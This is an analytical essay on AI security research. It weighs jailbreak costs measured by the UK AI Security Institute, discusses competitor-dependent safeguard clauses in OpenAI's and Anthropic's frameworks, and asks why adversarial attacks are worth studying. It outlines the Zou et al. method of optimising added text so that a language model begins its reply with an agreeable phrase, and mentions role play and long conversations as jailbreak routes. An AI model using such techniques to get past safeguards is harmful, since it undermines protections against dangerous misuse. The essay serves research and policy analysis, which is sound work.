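How much work a safeguard adds for an attacker depends on how long a jailbreak takes to find. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government described this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

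Davies (2025), a researcher at the Institute, gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. He also reports that, among the requests a model refuses, biological misuse took about 5 hours of work to elicit, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies evidently protect most where they expect the worst harm. Open models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

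At an invented rate of £100 an hour, the cost of a jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about £17 to £700. That increase is a good reason to use an open model if it would give the same help, but £700 is small compared with the cost of the rest of the project for someone who needs abilities that only the newest models have. The novices in the laboratory trial had up to 156 hours at the bench, and most of them still failed.

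These are hours of work by experts, however, and a novice might need far longer or never succeed. He might not have to try, because an expert who finds a universal jailbreak can share it. If 100 people split the £700 cost, each pays £7. But sharing a jailbreak also makes it easier to notice, and a company that learns of it can block it. The Institute's figures measure the work of finding a jailbreak, not how long it keeps working or how many people get to use it. They also date from 2025, so the current cost could be quite different.

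### What companies promise if a competitor is careless

Several AI companies have published frameworks that set out which model abilities they consider dangerous and what safeguards they will apply. A company with such a framework has to decide what to do if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Attackers could then use the competitor's model, and the company's own safeguards might prevent little harm while still annoying its customers.

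OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses this in a clause headed "Marginal risk". If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim. The group that reviews OpenAI's safeguards must also consider the risk that other companies' releases already pose when it makes ordinary decisions.

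The clause may not last in this form. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

OpenAI's clause lets it lower a safeguard after a competitor's release, whereas Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, makes some additional safeguards depend on what competitors do. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" and promises to stay in line with them only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The protections most relevant to jailbreaks do not depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing safeguards against helping with known chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers and continued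 testing for jailbreaks.

The case for such clauses starts from the fact that the public cares about total risk, whichever company it comes from. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others continued without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research at the front of the field. A safeguard that sends every attacker to a competitor blocks some honest biology students without reducing the harm.

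Another argument concerns honesty. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, concludes that a company does better to admit its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. A promise that a company quietly breaks under pressure gives outsiders less warning than a clause that requires a public announcement.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared. The most serious problem is that each company can point to the others while the total risk rises. Suppose that two companies' safeguards each stop 99% of attempts to get a certain kind of dangerous help, and a third company releases a comparable model whose safeguards stop 80%. The first two companies then lower their rates to 85%, which is still more protective than the third company's. If each attacker makes one attempt, the effect depends on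 which model the attacker uses.

| Share of attempts that succeed | Everyone uses the weakest model | Attackers divide equally among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Before the two companies respond | 20% | 7.3% |
| After they respond | 20% | 16.7% |

If all attackers go to the weakest model, the change is harmless and the clause works as intended, but if they use whichever model they already have an account with, the change more than doubles the number of successes. The clause relies on attackers taking the easiest route, but records of phishing and attacks on home computers suggest that many people keep using what they know. A fourth company could then cite the 85% as the new normal and release a model that stops 70%.

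OpenAI's requirement to stay ahead of the other developer doesn't prevent this slide, because 75% is more protective than 70%. The condition about overall risk has to prevent it, and that condition is hard to check. A randomised trial with 153 people couldn't determine whether the models hindered the attacker or helped a lot, so a company will rarely have evidence that could confirm or refute a small increase in risk. Small increases also compound. If ten successive decisions each raised the total risk by 4%, an amount nobody considered meaningful, the total would end up 48% higher.

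Comparing models with a fixed baseline would reveal how risk accumulates. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this in part of their policies. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical help to novices compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best models of 2023 as its baseline. Under these thresholds, a model doesn't count as less dangerous because a competitor has released a similar one. The companies consider what other models already make possible later, when they decide how strong the safeguards have to be. Anthropic also intends its regular risk reports to cover cases where a model's absolute risk is high but its marginal risk is low. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summarises such cases as "you should see the other guy". Readers of these reports could at least follow the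 total risk.

Competitors' safeguards can also change, and one company's decision can strengthen or weaken them. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies have since added classifiers against biological weapons. This is the company's own account of its influence, but GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted such frameworks. A company that weakens its safeguards because they make no difference today may lose some of that influence.

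The clauses allow weaker safeguards but don't require them. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has paused training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Neither statement binds the company the next time a competitor moves first. Anthropic's policy suggests that it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and decide whether their arguments for safety are adequate. A company that wanted to relax a safeguard would then have to convince someone who doesn't profit from the release.

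## Reasons to study an attack that nobody is expected to use

Researchers study attacks for reasons other than defence, and a company can benefit from a study even when the right decision is to install no defence. These are reasons to doubt the last step of the easier-alternative argument, which concludes that nobody needs to study an attack if a defence against it is worth little.

Suppose that a defence costs D, that there is a chance q that attackers will turn to the attack while the product is in use, and that the defence would then prevent harm H. If q × H is less than D, the company shouldn't install the defence on what it knows now. If it could learn from a study whether attackers will turn to the attack, it would install the defence only when needed, and would save

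q × (H − D)

on average. With a defence that costs £1 million, harm of £5 million and a 10% chance, the company is right not to install the defence today, yet the study would be worth £400,000 to it. If the chance is 0.1%, the study is worth only £4,000. Real studies are worth less than this, because researchers can measure how difficult an attack is but not what attackers will want. Publication may also help attackers, as the Cambridge paper on chip cards may have helped the gang that forged them. So if few people are ever likely to use an attack, research on it has less value for security, but not none. Some research doesn't depend on that chance at all.

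### Three motives

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives three common reasons to measure how well a model resists adversarial examples. The most familiar reason is to protect a system from somebody who will attack it. The easier-alternative argument applies to this reason because a security claim depends on what attackers will do. The guide lists road signs, the standard example, among the possible targets, but concedes in a footnote that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

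Another motive is to find out how badly a model can fail, whether or not anyone attacks it. Suppose that a system fails one time in a billion. An engineer who tests it on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and would need about three billion inputs for a 95% chance. Someone who searches deliberately for a failure may find one much sooner. The difference is between an average, which a few hundred or a few thousand random samples can estimate well, and a maximum, which they can't:

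average over images x of [ the largest error the model makes on any x′ close to x ]

Here the attack is only a way to search for a classifier's mistakes. Pushing a stop sign over is easier, but that doesn't matter because it teaches an engineer nothing about when the classifier misreads a standing sign.

The remaining motive is to compare models with people. On many tasks a model matches or beats people on ordinary inputs, but a small computed change to the input can reduce its accuracy to that of random guessing, far below what any person would score. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that models and people reach their decisions in fundamentally different ways, though they note that some adversarial examples also fool people in a hurry. Easier ways to cause a crash don't weaken this motive either. But a model can be useful without deciding as people do, so this motive supports scientific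 interest in the attack without making its study urgent.

The motive also determines how to run the experiment. A researcher who wants to stop spammers from fooling a particular filter that the spammers can't inspect needs a very different test from one who wants to measure the worst-case error of a car's vision system. If an author presents a paper as security work and a critic objects that knocking over a road sign would be easier, the author can defend the paper as a study of worst cases only if the experiments also suit that purpose. Even a purely scientific paper needs a threat model, because without one there may be no experiment that could prove its claims wrong.

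### What a search for the worst case can show

In a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, said he thinks about attackers even when he is worried about accidents, because if somebody trying to make a model fail can't do it, the model won't fail by chance either.

This reasoning works in only one direction, because a successful attack doesn't show that the same failure will ever happen by accident. In the 2018 critique, Gilmer and colleagues argue that a model should be easier to attack if it makes mistakes in a larger volume of the space of possible inputs. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in a separate passage, replying that the volume of errors is mostly irrelevant. The simplest gradient attack computes a single point for each image. Together these points have a volume of zero, so a random image would practically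 never be one of them, but most undefended models get them wrong and an attacker can compute them directly.

Goodfellow is right about security, but his example weakens the case for studying such errors as possible accidents, because the changes that dirt and bad light make to an image aren't computed to fool a model. Gilmer and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which random changes affected models less than computed ones, so computed changes may be a poor guide to what a car will meet on the road.

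A failed attack is more informative, but only if the search was good. Kannan and colleagues' paired defence looked strong until somebody ran the attack for longer. In his talk, Carlini gives a worse example, a defence presented at a leading security conference. The defended model labelled 92% of ordinary images correctly, and the inventors' own attack made it more accurate. Carlini changed one character of the code, which reversed the direction of the search, and accuracy fell to 5%.

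### The fruit fly of the field

In the keynote lecture published as *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) gives a practical reason why so many researchers studied small changes to pixels, even if such changes are neither a likely attack nor a likely accident. Testing a model on a new image requires the right label, and asking people to label every image that an attack produces is slow and expensive. If the change to a labelled image is small enough, the old label still applies, so a computer can check the model's answer.

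On this account, Goodfellow wanted the cap on the perturbation to be as large as possible without changing the correct label, because he wanted to test the model on as many images as he could. The cap was not meant to describe a stealthy vandal. He calls the exercise a "toy game" and compares it to drosophila, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. He says it is "not a current, applied security problem". In his footnote in the critique, he makes the same case more briefly and allows that such basic research may later matter for security.

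This is a good reply to people who call the research worthless because an attacker would use a bag. It doesn't justify the many papers that presented the toy game as protection for real cars, and Goodfellow doesn't try to defend them.

Some benefits of the research were unrelated to attackers. One example is virtual adversarial training, a way of learning from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The programmer finds the small change to an image that most alters the model's answer, and trains the model to give the same answer with and without it. This needs no label, so the model can also learn from the unlabelled images. Goodfellow reports that it was the best method in a thorough comparison published in 2018. But he says that in ordinary training with labelled images, adversarial examples have so far brought only temporary improvements.

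### From cats to language models

The most ambitious claim for this kind of research is that it prepares people for attacks that do matter. In his talk, Carlini showed a photograph that a leading model had labelled a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a change that people could hardly see, the model labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini agreed that this was no real threat, saying "No one is going to turn cats into guacamole." But he thought it pointed to a fundamental problem, which is that people can easily make a machine-learning model behave badly even if it behaves well on ordinary inputs.

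His audience worked on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and he told them that jailbreaks of language models posed the same problem.

The attack method also passed from images to text. A gradient attack uses the same calculation as training, but adjusts the input instead of the model's parameters. A paper that Carlini wrote with his adviser did much to make this the standard approach. In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”* (2022), Carlini recalls that the first conference to receive the original paper rejected it, partly because it lacked "clear motivation". By 2022 it was the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a computer security conference. Carlini warns that citations are a terrible measure of impact, so this shows that other researchers used the paper, not that it made anyone safer.

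In 2023, Zou and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. An attack on an image classifier looks for a change that makes a wrong label more likely. Their attack looks for a piece of extra text, s, that makes the model more likely to begin its reply to a request x with an agreeable phrase t, such as "Sure, I can help you with that". In symbols, the search tries to make

P(t | x, s)

as large as possible. Neither the model's developers nor its attackers have a formula for "harmful answer", so the agreeable phrase stands in for one. Sometimes the rest of the answer follows.

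The method became much less effective when it was applied to text instead of images. Gradients are a much rougher guide to what to change in text, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the resulting search as extremely inefficient and close to random. They report that human experts still found the worst failures, often through role play or long conversations. People were writing jailbreaks in ordinary language without any help from research on image attacks. Automated attacks have since improved, as the agents in *Claudini* showed, but those agents needed a library of published methods to start from.

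The early research on images probably gave later attackers and testers a head start, but we can't tell from the history how large it was. Every programmer who trains a neural network already uses gradients, so somebody might have used them to attack a language model anyway. The people who describe the connection also built their careers on the earlier work, although they hardly exaggerate its success. Carlini, for example, advised his audience to choose a problem that didn't require them to solve adversarial examples first.

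### Defences that worked only on the toy problem

The defences carried over much less well. Gilmer and colleagues write that the first researchers to use the standard cap hoped that solving the simple problem would also solve others. But the best defences came from training directly for the score, and they did not seem to help under other threat models. Other researchers broke the strongest defence for handwritten digits with changes that were small by a different measure. Goodfellow says that certified defences have the same limit, because the mathematical proof they come with covers only one way of measuring the change. In his slides, he calls the result the "disappointing outcome of toy game".

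There is a logical reason why knowledge of failures should carry over better than protection does. If A is the set of changes that the toy problem allows, and a real attacker can make all of those changes and others besides, his set B contains A, and

largest error over A ≤ largest error over B

Carlini and colleagues call work on small perturbations "a useful exercise" because a model that can't resist them will almost certainly not resist realistic attacks either. A model that does resist them may still fail against a real attacker.

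An attacker who targets physical objects, however, may not be able to make every change that the toy problem allows. Somebody with a sheet of stickers can't set each pixel in a car's camera, and published sign attacks often failed in the tests on commercial cars. Failure on the toy problem is therefore strong evidence about software that reads files directly, such as an ad-blocker, but weaker evidence about a car.

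### What nine thousand papers could have studied instead

A critic can accept that the early work on images was useful and still doubt that the later work was. Carlini told his audience that researchers had written over 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years and made very limited progress. On one standard set of small images, the best defences improved steadily until about 2020 and then hardly at all. The ideas that later helped people attack language models already existed in the first few years of this research.

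This objection compares a research project with others that the same people could do, so it applies even if attackers have no easier way to cause harm. It comes largely from people who study attacks themselves. In his slides for *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022), Carlini points out that cryptographers needed less than six years to arrive at AES, a cipher he calls "basically perfect", whereas undergraduates were still breaking new defences for neural networks after more than six. He asks on one slide, "Who even is the adversary here?" He wanted more work on attacks and defences for practical systems.

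Researchers have since turned to language models, which are certainly practical. Rando and colleagues, who include Carlini, argue that this has made progress harder to achieve and to recognise. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but somebody has to decide whether a language model's answer is harmful, and even people often can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Researchers commonly use another language model as the judge. A defence with a filter that resembles the judge can then get a nearly perfect score while missing everything the judge misses. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so researchers can't repeat earlier experiments.

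Rando and colleagues consider the reply that the problems look harder only because researchers have stopped studying toy problems. They accept that the standard cap was a simplification, but they don't want everyone to abandon simple problems. They recognise two good reasons to write a paper: to expose a real vulnerability and to advance scientific understanding. For the second, they recommend narrow, formal problems on which researchers can measure progress. Gilmer and colleagues give seemingly opposite advice, but they were addressing people who claimed to improve security.

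Rando and colleagues set too strict a standard for security in one respect. They write that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but that worst-case security has barely improved. A company doesn't always need to stop the worst case. The UK AI Security Institute still found jailbreaks in every system it tested, but one kind of attack took much more expert time.

Some research on attacks can lead companies to waste money on defences. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) examines attacks that extract personal information from a trained model. The most common is membership inference, which tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Suppose Alice tries this on her neighbour Neil. If the data cover only part of the population, the record she detects may belong to somebody else of the same age, job and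 postcode. If the data cover everybody, she learns nothing from finding that Neil is included, and she can infer his income only if everyone who matches his description earns about the same.

Domingo-Ferrer also cites a review of attacks on classifiers that set four conditions: the model hasn't memorised its training data, it is accurate enough to be worth attacking, the attack is reliable, and it doesn't need too much computing. None of the attacks in the review met all four. Yet differential privacy, a common protection that limits how much any one record can influence the model, can lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more.

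Domingo-Ferrer's standard for a successful attack is demanding because it requires Alice to be certain. An insurer might be satisfied with much less. Suppose one person in 100 is in a clinic's data, and an attack flags half of those people and 1% of everyone else. A flag raises the probability that someone was a patient from 1% to about 34%. Domingo-Ferrer also acknowledges that researchers have recovered training data from face recognition systems and language models. His warning is still reasonable, but it supports better research on attacks rather than less research, because companies can learn that an attack is weak only if someone tests it under realistic conditions.

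Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, suggests why such tests are less common than they should be. Researchers who need publications have good reason to prefer attacks, because they need to show only that one attack works on one system, perhaps under favourable conditions. To publish a defence, they have to persuade reviewers that no attack of the relevant kind works, and a later paper may prove them wrong. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of the field and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In 15 other surveys the average ratio was 2.15 to 1.

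These ratios depend heavily on which reviews Zhang chose, because a review of black-box attacks naturally cites few defences and a review of certified defences cites few attacks. Leaving out either review changes the ratios a lot, as the table shows. The table counts a paper once for each review that cites it, so its first ratio is higher than 1.24.

| Reviews included | Attack papers cited | Defence papers cited | Ratio |
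|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the review of black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the review of certified defences | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |

Attacks outnumber defences in every row, but nobody knows what the right ratio would be. Companies also keep many of their defences secret, which makes defences look scarcer than they are. Zhang accepts this and doesn't ask for fewer attack papers. The difference between conferences is better evidence. In the same sample, security conferences and journals published 2.1 attack papers for every defence paper, while AI ones published 1.12. This suggests that reviewers' habits affect what people study, although researchers may also send their attack papers to security conferences.

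### What the author of an attack paper should state

A reader can judge whether an attack deserves study only if the author states the motive for studying it. If the motive is security, the author should also name the easiest alternative route to the same goal and explain why the attack is still worth studying. Gilmer and colleagues ask for at least one real system as motivation, and praise a paper on spam as a model. The researchers in that case noticed that spammers were misspelling words to get past filters, and built a filter that could handle the misspellings. Because spammers were already using the attack, the researchers didn't have to argue that no easier method would work.

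A paper on stop sign stickers is harder to justify. An honest security paper would say that pushing the sign over is easier, and give some evidence that somebody has a goal that only the sticker serves. Without such evidence, the paper could drop the security claim and explain what the sticker pattern reveals about the classifier that photographs of dirty or damaged signs do not.

An attack can be worth studying even if criminals have easier options and few will ever use it. Online fraud was easier than the Cambridge attack on stolen chip cards, but even if only one thief ever used the Cambridge attack, his victim would need someone to have shown that a receipt confirming the PIN could be false.
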